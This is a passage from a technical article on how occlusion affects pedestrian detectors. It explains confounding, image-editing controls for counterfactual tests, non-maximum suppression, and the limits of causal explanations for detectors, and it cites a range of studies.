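| YOLOv12-S, further trained on pedestrians | 22.9% | 20.9 | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Average of all eight | 22.5% | 22.7 | 17.9 | 12.6 |

For Cascade R-CNN, a close relative of the detector in the drone experiment, hiding an ankle hurt detection only slightly more than hiding a shoulder. The difference was largest for the general-purpose versions of YOLOv12, but part of it may come from how the study scored them. These versions were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose boxes enclose only the visible part of a person, whereas the EuroCity annotators drew boxes around the estimated whole body. A box that fit only the visible half of a person would again count as a miss.

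Further training on street photographs with full-body boxes cut the ankle gap for YOLOv12-S from 32.7 to 20.9 points, which fits this explanation. But the artefact can't account for the whole result, because excluding the two general-purpose versions still leaves an average ankle gap of 19.4 points and an average shoulder gap of 12.0.

The detectors also missed people whose legs were straight and close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent. An engineer who fills in hidden legs should therefore try several poses, since detection may improve less with a standing figure than with a striding one.

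### What else differs when the legs are hidden

Galdi and Giot compared each person with and without a body part covered. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared different people, some whose legs happened to be hidden and some whose legs were visible, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A difference is a confounder if it affects both whether the legs are hidden and whether the detector misses the person.

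Distance is an obvious candidate, because more objects can come between the camera and someone far away, and distant people are also smaller in the image. Suppose a detector misses 5% of nearby people and 25% of distant people, and hidden legs make no difference at all. Suppose also that distant people have their legs hidden more often. In an invented sample of 2,000 people, the misses might look like this:

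| | Legs hidden | Legs visible |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Far | 150 of 600 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Everyone | 160 of 800 (20%) | 140 of 1,200 (12%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of eight points, although hiding the legs has no effect on anyone. The gap disappears when we compare people at the same distance. To estimate what would happen if everyone's legs were hidden, we calculate the miss rate at each distance *d* and weight it by the share of all people at that distance:

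$$P(\text{miss if legs hidden})=\sum_d P(\text{miss}\mid\text{legs hidden},d)\,P(d)$$

Here that gives 15%, and the same calculation for visible legs also gives 15%. It works only if *d* includes every important confounder.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* repeated its analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the sample. The differences between body regions persisted, so distance probably doesn't explain most of them. But this check still groups people 120 pixels tall with people 400 pixels tall, and it doesn't account for lighting, clutter or how much of the body is hidden.

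The effect of which part is hidden is especially hard to separate from the effect of how much of the body is hidden. Someone behind a van with only their head showing has hidden ankles, knees, hips, wrists, elbows and shoulders, so they count toward the gap for each of those joints. The ankle gap therefore includes the effect of hiding the other body parts that tend to be hidden along with an ankle.

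The study also counts joints hidden by the person's own body. The eyes were hidden in about half of the people, in many cases surely because the person had turned away from the camera. The detectors found people facing away slightly more reliably than people facing the camera. The small gap for eyes and noses is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an obstacle covered someone's head.

A pedestrian who hides another pedestrian creates two problems that a parked car does not. The hidden person's box contains a second person's body, and non-maximum suppression may delete one of the two people's boxes. Feifel and colleagues use outlines of every object in the scene to separate people hidden by other pedestrians from people hidden by cars, signs or plants. Splitting the joint data the same way would bring the comparison closer to the person behind the parked car.

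Simulators make such comparisons easier. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) used scenes from the CARLA simulator, with records of each pedestrian's distance, visible percentage and size in pixels, and of how accurately the tested model picked them out. Researchers can use records like these to match pedestrians who are equally distant and differ mainly in how much of them is visible.

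### Does the camera's height explain the disagreement?

A drone films people from above, which shortens their legs in the image and makes their heads and shoulders more prominent. This could explain why the upper body mattered so much in Galdi and Giot's experiment. If so, the same experiment with a camera at car height should give a different result.

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) had already run a very similar experiment on KITTI's German street scenes in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*. They pasted a picture of a cardboard box over the upper half of each pedestrian, as if the person were carrying it, and in a separate test pasted a brick wall over the lower half. They trained a small YOLO detector and compared its confidence on 314 images containing pedestrians before and after each edit.

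| | Average precision | Average confidence | Images with detection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.874 | 0.844 | – |
| Lower half behind a wall | 0.817 | 0.81 | 1.0% |
| Upper half behind a box | 0.791 | 0.704 | 8.3% |

An image counted as lost if the confidence fell by more than 0.5 or the detection disappeared. The upper half was again more important, so the camera's height can't be the whole explanation. However, the precision figures differ much less than those for lost detections. The edits also had a few odd effects. In one image, the detector found a distant pedestrian only after the box covered their upper half.

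An older study of EuroCity Persons, the collection behind the joint results, points the same way. Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*, divided each person into parts such as the face, torso and upper legs. They then hid different combinations of parts, fully or partly, up to 4,096 times per person. For each edited image they measured

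$$q=\mathrm{DICE}(P,G)\cdot c$$

where *c* is the detector's class score and DICE measures how well its box *P* overlaps the annotated box *G*, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They then fitted a linear model that predicts *q* from how visible each part is, and used each part's coefficient as its relevance.

The torso and face mattered most to their detector, RetinaNet. In images from the same collection, the upper body thus appears to matter more when researchers edit the images, and the lower body when they compare different people. The comparison is imperfect because Günder and colleagues used another detector and only 98 people, chosen from the 100 largest in the collection. A linear model also can't represent one body part substituting for another, such as legs that matter only when the torso is hidden.

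### Area and unfamiliar patches

Larger patches might do more harm simply because they hide more of the person. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of area with 820 people in ten groups, from almost fully visible to 90–99% hidden. To estimate how much of each body was hidden, they adapted a rule from burn treatment. Some obstacles were real and others were pasted in. Across seven general-purpose detectors, the share of people detected generally began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden, though for RetinaNet the decline began at about 30%.

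Gilroy and colleagues also separated the 568 people whose heads were visible from the 252 whose heads were hidden, and tested three of the detectors on each group. Performance declined in both groups as more of the body was hidden, so a visible head didn't stop the detectors from missing people. They built their benchmark because ordinary datasets such as KITTI mix the effects of occlusion with those of distance, size and lighting.

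Area probably explains some of the drone results as well, since covering the lower half caused more missed detections than covering only the lower legs. But covering the upper half, which has the same area as the lower half, caused more than three times as many misses. Covering the head, which is an eighth of the box, also caused almost as many misses as covering the lower legs, which take up a quarter.

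Unlike a parked car, a patch of flat colour doesn't add a second object to the scene, but it will rarely have appeared in a detector's training images. Günder and colleagues found that the type of fill affects the result, as the torso appeared considerably more relevant when they hid parts with random noise than when they used inpainting. Henriksson and colleagues pasted in pictures of real objects and still found the upper half of the body more important than the lower half, so flat colour may exaggerate this difference but is unlikely to have created it.

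Training offers another possible explanation. Qiu, Shen and Zuo (2026), in *STG*, placed a grid of 45 points on each of 19,654 pedestrians in the training images of CityPersons, another collection of street scenes. A point at the head was hidden in only 9% of the pedestrians. Because obstacles hide feet more often than heads, a detector trained on street scenes sees many people whose legs are hidden but very few whose legs are visible and upper bodies hidden.

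Henriksson and colleagues provide some support for this. They also trained one detector to find only upper halves and another to find only lower halves. On unedited images, these had average precisions of 0.852 and 0.845, close to the full-body detector's 0.874. Legs evidently contain enough information to find most pedestrians, but a detector trained on whole bodies relies more on the upper half. A proper test of the explanation would be to train a detector on people whose upper bodies are usually hidden and see whether the pattern reverses.

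The results from edited and unedited photographs are therefore compatible. In ordinary traffic, the pedestrians that detectors miss often have hidden legs, partly because pedestrians with hidden legs also tend to be farther away, in more cluttered scenes and more hidden overall. When researchers cover only the lower half of the body, detectors still find most of the pedestrians they found before. The missing joints probably don't explain the whole 21-point gap, so making the legs visible would probably improve detection by less than that.

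However, both kinds of evidence describe averages. Some people in the drone images seem to have gone undetected because their lower halves were covered, and the same could be true of the person behind the parked car.

### How newer detectors cope

Detectors still struggle with people who are mostly hidden. On CityPersons, the best heavy-occlusion result in Feifel and colleagues' list was F2DNet's log-average miss rate of 32.6% in 2022. Qiu and colleagues reported 32.05% in August 2026. On the standard subset of more visible people, the rates were 8.7% and 7.41%, respectively. These results suggest slow progress on the hardest cases, although Qiu and colleagues' detector may not be the best available, since they compare it mainly with others that learn only from full-body boxes.

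Results on KITTI are more encouraging. In the November 2026 test by Onyenweaku and colleagues, YOLOv8x missed 10% of partly occluded pedestrians, much closer to its rate for fully visible people than to its rate for largely occluded ones. However, the datasets define occlusion levels differently. "Heavy" occlusion means more than 80% hidden in EuroCity Persons and starts at 35% hidden in CityPersons, while KITTI's annotators judged whether someone was difficult to see.

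Compact detectors, which suit the limited computing power in a vehicle, miss many more people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DensePed-Lite*, compared recent ones on CityPersons images shrunk to 640 by 640 pixels. Recall was 49.6% for YOLO26n, 50.9% for YOLOv13n and 52.1% for D-FINE-N. Their own detector, which lowers a box's score when its edges are uncertain, reached 52.9%. These figures cover everyone in the test images, so small and distant people may account for many of the misses.

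Studies often don't report results for specific levels of occlusion. *Occlusion-Aware Image and Video Perception for Vulnerable Road User Detection* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 studies published between 2009 and 2025 and found many claims about practical use hard to assess, partly for this reason.

One common remedy is to cover parts of people during training so that the detector learns to detect people when those parts are hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that this raised average precision on KITTI's hard cases by 4.1 percentage points. A similar technique lowered it by 0.4 points on CityPersons' hard cases.

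The choice of training images had a much larger effect when they tested their detectors on 350 street scenes from Lagos. The detector trained on KITTI fell from an average precision of 0.88 on KITTI images to 0.45 in Lagos, while the one trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 there. An engineer in Lagos would therefore need to repeat any test of hidden legs locally, using the car's own detector.

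## Was it the legs, the missing car or the editing that changed the result?

Suppose the engineer removes the parked car from the photograph and fills in the road and the person's legs, and the score rises from 0.31 to 0.78 (these scores are also invented). The detector now finds the person, perhaps because the legs are visible. But the edit also removed a car and replaced part of the photograph with an image generator's output, and either change could have raised the score.

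*Beyond Overall Accuracy* notes that the obstacle in front of hidden legs is often a vehicle, so ordinary photographs rarely separate the effect of the legs from the effect of the car. The engineer has to make more images to do that.

### How a car or a generator could change the score

A box around the whole person contains about as much car as person. The door and wheel arch may lower the pedestrian score whether or not the legs are missing, and a dark coat may stand out less against a dark car.

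The generator can affect the score by changing parts of the picture that were meant to stay the same. Most generators work on a compressed copy of the photograph. In *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026) point out that this slightly changes even the pixels outside the marked region. Noh and Chang found that earlier completion methods often distorted the visible part of a person, especially the face. Their own method lost the word "Seattle" from one photograph until they added a final adjustment. Since pedestrian detectors seem to rely most on the upper body, damage there could easily affect the score.

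It is hard to predict whether editing will make an object easier or harder to detect. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) added generated images of unusual objects to photographs of roads and ran several detectors on them. Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a written prompt describes, missed 14% of the real objects and 16% of the generated ones when prompted with "object". Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a fixed list of classes, missed 79% of the real objects but only 38% of the generated ones. The generated objects were of different kinds from the real ones, which may explain much of that gap. Still, a detector may not respond to generated legs exactly as it would to real ones.

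### Four images instead of two

The engineer can separate the causes by making the change in stages and running the detector after each one.

| Image | Score | Change | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.31 | – | – |
| Same car, regenerated | 0.36 | +0.05 | Generated pixels |
| Hedge in place of the car | 0.55 | +0.19 | A different obstacle |
| Legs shown, nothing in front | 0.78 | +0.23 | Legs, and no obstacle |

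With a detection threshold of 0.5, the model detects the person once the hedge replaces the car, while the legs are still hidden. An engineer who compared only the top and bottom rows would have credited the legs with the detection, even though changing the obstacle was enough to produce it. The legs still seem to help, because showing them raises the score by a further 0.23.

For the regenerated car, the generator redraws the area it will later fill with legs, but draws a car of the same shape and colour. Nothing about the street changes, so any change in the score comes from the editing. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives a similar test from Pearl's theory of causation. Setting a variable to the value it already has should leave everything else as it was, a property called composition. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*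 (2025) measures departures from it as

$$\text{Comp}=\lVert x-F(x,a,a)\rVert_1$$

Here *F*(*x*, *a*, *a′*) is the program that turns an image *x* with attributes *a* into one with attributes *a′*, and the bars mean the sum of the differences between pixels. The engineer should also record the difference in the detector's score, because a tiny difference in pixels can change the score a lot.

A good result on this test isn't enough, because a program that always returns the original image gets a perfect composition score but is useless, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes. The engineer also has to check that the program makes the requested change. For the legs, a separate pose estimator could confirm that the edited picture contains knees and ankles where the car used to be.

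The hedge has to cover exactly the same part of the body as the car did, or the two images will also differ in which part of the body is visible. The replacement also shouldn't look like legs, so a row of fence posts wouldn't work. Testing one hedge proves little. If the person's score is about 0.55 behind a wall, a skip or a hedge, but about 0.36 behind several different cars, something about cars is probably lowering it. If the scores vary as much among cars as between cars and hedges, the rise from 0.36 to 0.55 may be an accident of one picture.

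A simple precaution keeps the rest of the photograph out of the comparison. After each edit, a program pastes the original pixels back wherever the picture was supposed to stay the same. Röhrich and colleagues do this to keep the labels on their training images valid:

$$\tilde x=(1-M)\odot x_{\text{gen}}+M\odot x$$

The mask *M* is 1 where the original photograph *x* must be kept and 0 where the generated image $x_{\text{gen}}$ may replace it. The person's head and torso are then identical in all four images. However, pasting can leave a visible seam along the edge of the mask. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that this happens because generated regions often differ from their surroundings in brightness, saturation or hue. In the street scene, the seam would run across the person's waist. The image with the regenerated car has a seam in the same place,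 which is another reason to use it as the baseline.

Each row of the table also needs many images. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 completions passed the threshold. If 5 of 100 images with a regenerated car also pass (another invented number), the engineer should compare 40 with 5, because regenerating the car sometimes flips the result without showing any legs.

### The split depends on the order

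The table gives 0.19 to the change of obstacle and 0.23 to the legs. A different order of edits could have given a different split. Starting from the regenerated car, the engineer could draw the legs over the car door, which makes the physically impossible picture described earlier, and remove the car afterwards. Suppose that picture scores 0.70:

| | Legs hidden | Legs visible |
|---|---|---|
| Car in the picture | 0.36 | 0.70 |
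| Car gone | 0.55 (hedge) | 0.78 |

Along this route, the legs add 0.34 and the car's removal adds only 0.08. The total is 0.42 either way, but the flip now happens when the legs appear.

Write *f*(*c*, *l*) for the score, with *c* = 1 if the car is gone and *l* = 1 if the legs are visible. The legs' share is

$$\text{car first: } f(1,1)-f(1,0)\qquad\text{legs first: } f(1,1)-f(0,0)-\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big]=f(0,1)-f(0,0)$$

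These are equal only if showing the legs adds the same amount with and without the car. Here it doesn't, perhaps because each change supplies much of what the detector lacked, leaving less for the other to add. A common solution is to average over both orders of making the changes, which gives the legs 0.285 and the car 0.135. This treats the two changes equally, but the engineer should report all four scores because the averages don't show the more useful finding, that either change alone was enough for a detection.

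(The comparison isn't perfectly clean. While the legs are hidden, something has to hide them, so "car gone" means a hedge in one column and an open road in the other.)

The choice of starting scene can even hide a cause. *What Do They See?* and many other studies remove objects from a driving scene one at a time. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) argues that this can make two objects both look irrelevant when either alone would affect the car. If two vehicles each block a left turn, removing one leaves the other in the way, and the car's plan stays the same. The study instead starts with an empty road, where the car can turn freely, and adds the objects one by one. Each vehicle then stops the turn. For the half-hidden pedestrian, a parked car and poor light might each be enough to cause the miss. Removing only the car would then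 wrongly suggest that the car didn't matter, and improving only the light would do the same for the light.

### When another pedestrian is in front

If the obstacle is another person, the flip can have a fourth cause that doesn't require any change in the hidden person's score. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate detections by deleting any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than a fixed limit, so it can also delete a correct box when two people stand close together.

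Suppose a detector draws boxes around two people. Each box is 60 pixels wide and 150 tall, and one is 15 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 6,750 pixels and together cover 11,250, so their intersection over union is 0.6. The person in front scores 0.90, the one behind scores 0.62, and the overlap limit is 0.5. The detector has found both people, but suppression deletes the lower-scoring box because the overlap exceeds the limit. When the engineer removes the person in front, the other box is kept, so the result changes even if the newly visible legs added nothing to its score of 0.62.

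No overlap limit avoids the problem. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) explains that a low limit loses heavily overlapped objects, while a high one lets in duplicates where objects are sparse, so it adjusts the limit to the local crowding. *NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) compares only the visible parts of pedestrians, which overlap less than their full boxes.

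The effect of suppression varies widely. On CrowdHuman, *Order Matters* (2026) found that suppression with a limit of 0.7 lowered average precision by only 0.1 to 0.3 points for several detectors. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes a much worse case in a system that uses laser scanners, where a limit of 0.3 removed detections of people standing less than a metre from someone else. Raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians alone increased mean average precision from 0.075 to 0.430. With suppression off, it was 0.038.

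The engineer can check for this cause without editing the photograph by looking at the boxes before suppression. If the original photograph already produced a well-placed box above the detection threshold, suppression caused the miss. A parked car seldom causes this problem, because many detectors apply suppression separately to each class. Some newer detectors don't need suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two sets of outputs, one that requires suppression and one that doesn't, so whether suppression is a possible cause can depend on which set the car's software uses.

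### The filling changes the measured effect

Researchers were concerned about editing artefacts before today's image generators existed. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird and filled the outlined area in four ways. They counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Filling | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
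| Flat grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

All four fillings were supposed to remove the bird, but blur, grey and noise left its outline visible. A researcher who used blur would have concluded, without good evidence, that the classifier could often work without the bird.

In their picture of a railway freight car, the effect of removing a region depended heavily on what replaced it. The classifier gave the original a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the picture with a grey patch cut this to 0.391, but filling the same patch with generated content gave 0.840, because the generator had completed the freight car. In another test, they left the freight car in place and greyed out the background, and the probability fell to 0.003. With a generated background, it was 0.898.

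Realistic filling therefore removes one source of error, but it doesn't guarantee the intended edit. A generator can repair the parked car instead of drawing legs, just as one repaired the freight car. Chang and colleagues also found that heat maps changed with the filling. They recommended treating the covered region as unknown and averaging the classifier's output over many plausible fillings, which at least prevents one odd picture from deciding the result.

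### Seals that became boats

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a YOLOv9 model to detect harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They then edited test images and counted how often the model's predictions flipped. The model had made at least one detection above their threshold of 0.40 in 44 of the 76 test images, and in those 44 they used Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with ice or water.

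In 36 of the 44 images, the detector then found nothing. The average top score fell from 0.70 to 0.11, counting images without a detection as zero. As with the completed legs, this average isn't typical of the individual images, because most fell to zero and the other eight must have averaged about 0.59. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies more on the seals' bodies than on their surroundings. In a second experiment that supports this, they pasted the original seals onto 15 generated backgrounds, including deserts and offices, and detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 images. These losses were concentrated in a few settings, and a third were on beaches.

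Their attempt to turn the seals into boats was less successful. The generator drew a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 images, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those 20, a flip rate of 50%. In the other 24, the seal disappeared but no boat replaced it. The published flip rate of 59% covers all 44 images, so it mixes the effects of boats and failed edits.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. That may be right, but the program drew each boat inside a seal-shaped region, so the seal's outline could have remained after the edit, much as the outline did for the grey and blurred birds. Drawing the boats in rectangular regions would help to test this. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues reran their edits with rectangles but report only the running times, not how often the detector still found a seal.

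Two of their examples show the risk of relying on a single edited photograph. In one, one filling led to no detection and a nearly identical filling led to a score of 0.45. In the other, removing one seal raised the score of its neighbour. Standard non-maximum suppression can't explain the higher score, because it deletes boxes without changing the scores of the rest. The detector's score for an animal evidently depends partly on what is around it, so removing a car might raise the score of the person behind it.

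### Removing objects from a driving model's view

Several 2026 studies apply the same kind of edit to models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. *What Do They See?* tests Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. It removes objects from the images with Google's Gemini image tools and measures how far the planned path moves on average. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35.

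The study assumes that, because its fillings are realistic, these shifts are caused by the missing object and not by the editing. It reports no test in which the program repaints a region without removing anything. Such a test might have been useful, because larger edited regions tended to produce larger shifts. This could mean that large objects matter more, but the editing itself could also produce this pattern. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket.

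Another problem is that Alpamayo 1 draws its paths partly at random, so the study ran everything three times with different random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene across all three runs, and only 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. *What Do They See?* interprets this as evidence that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation between runs may instead have been about as large as the differences between many of the objects. Running the unedited photographs with different seeds would show how much the path moves from randomness alone.

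Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, include several of these missing controls. They removed pedestrians from real street photographs and tested six driving models. A separate detector that played no part in the driving found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones, so most removals had worked. They also pasted generated patches onto empty road, which moved the planned path 5 to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. Editing artefacts therefore had a real but fairly small effect, at least for this editing program and these models.

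For comparison, they made every photograph darker and bluer, as if taken at night, which shouldn't change where a car needs to go. Removing the pedestrian moved the models' paths only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as this change of lighting did. The ratio was 0.25 for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model in *What Do They See?*. If the earlier version is similarly sensitive to lighting, we may learn little about missing objects from many of its smaller responses to them. An engineer could make the same comparison for the street scene. If slightly darkening the whole photograph moves the score by 0.2, a rise of 0.23 from showing the legs is less impressive than it looks.

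The choice of editing program also matters. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three object-removal programs on realism, completeness and preservation of the rest of the picture. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline. The researchers discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail light. With the remaining edits, the driving models' written reasoning no longer mentioned the removed objects, which suggests that the edits worked. An engineer who discards bad edits should do so before running the detector, because someone who has seen the results might reject only the edits that gave an unwelcome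 answer.

### Testing the method on people whose legs are known

These controls help explain a flip, but they don't show whether the generated legs produce the same result as the real ones would. To test that, the engineer can take photographs of fully visible people, paste parked cars over their legs, fill in the hidden parts and run the detector on all three versions. The result on the original photograph is the one the completed version should match. Agarwal and Nguyen's results suggest using pictures of real cars rather than grey rectangles.

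Noh and Chang followed the first part of this procedure in their tests on artificially covered people, but they scored the pictures, not the effect on a pedestrian detector. In *Imagine the Unseen*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) come closer to the detection question by training a network to fill in the detector's internal features for the hidden parts, so that these resemble the features of fully visible people. This method produces no picture to inspect, and it changes the detector, so it can't show how an existing detector would respond to visible legs.

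The results need careful scoring because flips are rare. Covering the lower legs changed recall by only about three points in the drone experiment described earlier. Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 people, and uncovering the real legs turns a miss into a detection for 30 of them and changes nothing for the rest. The completions might do this:

| | Real legs flip the result | Real legs change nothing |
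|---|---|---|
| Completed legs flip the result | 18 | 20 |
| Completed legs change nothing | 12 | 950 |

The model makes the same prediction from the completed legs as from the real ones for 968 of the 1,000 people, an accuracy of 96.8%. A program that returned the covered photograph untouched would agree for 970, so the engineer should look at the flips separately. The completions reproduced 18 of the 30 real flips, or 60%. They produced 38 flips in total, and only those 18 were real, so a flip on a new photograph would be more likely to be wrong than right.

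Even the 60% is uncertain, because with only 30 real flips the 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 78%. It would help to select people whom the detector misses when their legs are covered, because flips are more common in that group and these are the cases that investigations of missed pedestrians examine. In the drone experiment, showing the lower half of the body led the detector to find about 15% of such people.

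The same photographs can test whether the share of successful completions can be read as a probability. The engineer would gather all the people for whom about 40 of 100 completions pass the threshold and count how often the detector finds them in the original photographs. It should find about 40% of them. If it finds only 15%, the generated legs are too easy to detect, and the engineer should discount future results accordingly.

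Good results would still apply mainly to people like those in the test. A pasted car casts no shadow on the person, and people whose whole bodies are visible may stand differently from those stepping out between parked cars. The engineer can reduce these differences by choosing pedestrians of similar size and in similar light from the car's own camera footage.

### Where the true legs can be found

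A simulator already contains the hidden legs, so they don't have to be guessed. It can also produce pictures that no camera could take, such as one with the car removed and the person's legs left undrawn, which would separate the effect of the legs from the effect of removing the car. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator to remove each object in turn while keeping the rest of the scene unchanged, then measures how a planning model drives. That model receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so the edits leave no artefacts, but testing a detector would require the simulator to draw the picture.

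Simulated pictures don't look exactly like photographs, and that difference can have a larger effect than the one under study. One of the six models Yang and colleagues tested had learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. On real photographs, it planned to travel more than twice as far as the human driver had. When removing a pedestrian changed its plan substantially, the plan it had made with the pedestrian visible more often went closer to the pedestrian than farther away. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this to the move from simulation to reality. A detector trained on photographs could likewise make errors on simulated streets. A simulator is therefore better for checking the method, for instance by comparing completed legs with true ones, than for determining what would have happened on a particular street.

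Later video frames may show the right trousers and shoes, but they usually don't show the pose the legs were in when the detector missed the person, because a walking person's legs change position several times a second. *Detecting Invisible People* (2020) uses neighbouring frames and depth estimates to follow people who are completely hidden, assuming that they keep moving at a constant speed. It predicts where a person is but not what their legs look like. An engineer could take the clothing from a later frame and try several stages of a stride. Running the detector on the later frame would be easier, but the person would have moved by then.

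Yang and colleagues plan to record real pairs next, photographing the same scene with and without a pedestrian. The engineer could vary the obstacle instead, by photographing a volunteer behind a parked car, having someone drive the car away and taking another photograph. The volunteer's legs would be real, and neither picture would contain generated content. Although such pairs couldn't recover the hidden legs of the person in the original photograph, a few hundred would give the engineer a direct measure of how often removing a car lets the model detect a pedestrian it had missed. They would also provide a strict test for any program meant to do the same by editing.

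## What does a changed detection show about how the model reasons?

Suppose the controls have gone as well as they could. Regenerating the parked car leaves the score at 0.31, replacing it with a hedge raises the score only to 0.34, and showing the legs raises it above 0.5 in 96 of 100 completions (all invented numbers). The engineer can then say with some confidence that hiding the legs was a cause of the miss in this scene. These results don't establish that the detector looks for legs, because the engineer has observed only the pixels and the score, not how the detector gets from one to the other.

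### What "a cause of the miss" means

The simplest test for a cause, that the outcome would not have happened without it, is too narrow. In the earlier example at dusk, the detector found the person only when both the hidden legs and the poor light were changed, so by this test neither one caused the miss.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a broader definition, which they adapt from work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A pixel is a cause of a classifier's label if there is a set of other pixels with two properties. Masking any part of that set leaves the label unchanged, but masking the whole set together with the pixel changes it. If the smallest such set has *k* members, the pixel's degree of responsibility is

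$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and a pixel that is not a cause gets zero.

The same definition works for the miss if we replace pixels with features of the scene. At dusk, improving the light or showing the legs alone doesn't produce a detection, but doing both does. The hidden legs and the light are therefore each a cause with *k* = 1 and a responsibility of 1/2. In the new example, showing the legs is enough, so *k* = 0 and their responsibility is 1.

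This claim is more about the picture than the street. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), from the same research group, treats pixels as causally independent, on the grounds that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent. That is reasonable for masking, since covering a cat's ear does not alter the pixels of its eye. But driving a car away changes the door, the shadow and the exposed legs together. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) acknowledges that pixels may well have causal connections and that current approaches ignore them. So the engineer's claim about the street still depends on the completions being right.

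### A detector that only measures height

Imagine a detector that finds the upright shape in a region, measures its height *h* in pixels and returns

$$f=\min\!\left(1,\frac{h}{240}\right)$$

The person behind the car would be 150 pixels tall if fully visible, but only the upper 75 pixels show. This detector gives the person a score of 0.31, which rises to 0.63 when the legs are revealed. Nothing in its formula concerns legs, but it would still pass every control in the previous section, because replacing the car with a regenerated car or a hedge leaves the person's visible height at 75 pixels.

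Compare it with a second imaginary detector, which finds a person whenever it has both a torso and a pair of legs in view:

| Edited picture | Height detector | Leg detector |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from the waist up | Missed | Missed |
| Standing, in trousers | Found | Found |
| Standing, in a floor-length skirt | Found | Missed |
| Plain grey column where the legs would be | Found | Missed |
| Sitting on the kerb, legs stretched out | Missed | Found |
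| Standing, in trousers, but only 100 pixels tall | Missed | Found |

The engineer's original test covers only the top two rows, where the detectors give the same results, so the flip can't show that the real detector looks for legs.

No working detector is this crude, since every lamp post would trigger it. But a real one could still have learned to rely partly on a similar rule, because fully visible pedestrians in street photographs are nearly always tall and narrow. The 31-city study found an effect of leg pose, which is some evidence that detectors use more than height. However, that study compared different people, and an engineer could test the point more directly by drawing the grey column.

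Even when part of the leg matters, it may be a smaller part than the engineer thinks. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) looks for small parts of an image that are enough for a detector to keep its original label. When the program masked everything except a foot in a photograph of a fully visible person, the YOLO detector still reported a person. If a foot can be enough, revealing a pair of legs might lead the detector to report a person only because it also reveals the feet.

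### Needing legs

A detector doesn't necessarily need whatever produced a detection. The foot was enough for that detector to find the person, but with the rest of the body in view, it would very likely have found the person without the foot.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, separate these ideas with two masking tests. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label with everything else masked. It is necessary if masking that set alone changes the label. Each definition also requires that no smaller part of the set would do. They call a set that passes both tests "complete". Across three classifiers and three collections of photographs, their program found sufficient sets that averaged about 4% of the image. Complete sets that also restored the classifier's original confidence took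 up about 53%.

In the street scene, adding the legs to the visible upper body was enough for the detector to find the person. The body-part experiments contradict the broader claim that the detector needs legs, because covering people's lower halves reduced detections only slightly. Legs can be decisive for a person whose torso is faint against a dark wall but irrelevant for someone in a bright coat.

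### Having a concept of a leg

It isn't obvious what this would amount to in a detector. At a minimum, we would presumably expect an internal state that responds to legs in different clothes, poses and views, and that the detector uses to compute the score. A changed detection can't show whether such a state exists. A detector could find the person in 96 of 100 completions using separate cues for shoes, the gap between two trouser legs and a bent knee, with nothing internal that connects them.

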